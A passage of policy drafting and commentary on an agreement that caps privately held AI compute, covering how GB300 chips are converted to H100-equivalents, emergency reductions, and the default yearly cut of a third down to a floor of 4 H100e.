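7. If the council does not agree on the limits by 1 June, both fall by a third on 1 July, but not below 4 H100-equivalents and 320 gigabytes.
8. The director may lower either limit in an emergency. Owners then have 60 days to comply, and the reduction lasts for 180 days unless the council extends it.

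The first two paragraphs remove the choice between a 16-bit rate and TPP, so both owners and inspectors count a GB300 as 3.8 H100e. The third prevents a manufacturer from getting a chip under the limit by publishing a low rate.

TPP is still lenient on 4-bit training. A stricter rule would take a chip's highest dense rate in any format of up to 16 bits and divide it by 1,979, the same figure for the H100. A GB300 would then count as 7.6 H100e, and an owner could have two of them instead of four. The stricter rule would match the draft's limit on training runs better, but it would double the GB300's count even for an owner who never used its 4-bit mode.

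The default yearly reduction of a third assumes that a research ban slows algorithmic progress to about 1.5 times a year. If the council reached no agreement, the cap would fall from 16 to 10.7 H100e, then to 7.1 and 4.7, and reach the floor of 4 in the fourth year. The floor is equivalent to about 12 high-end gaming GPUs, and a lower cap would bring many more ordinary owners under the rule.

A government that wanted a stricter cap could exploit this default by refusing every compromise. Under the current draft, a government that prefers the existing cap has the same advantage. Risking too strict a cap is reasonable in a safety agreement, but a government that opposed the reductions might withdraw if they continued. The default also stops lowering the cap once it reaches the floor, and any further lasting reduction would again need both governments to agree.
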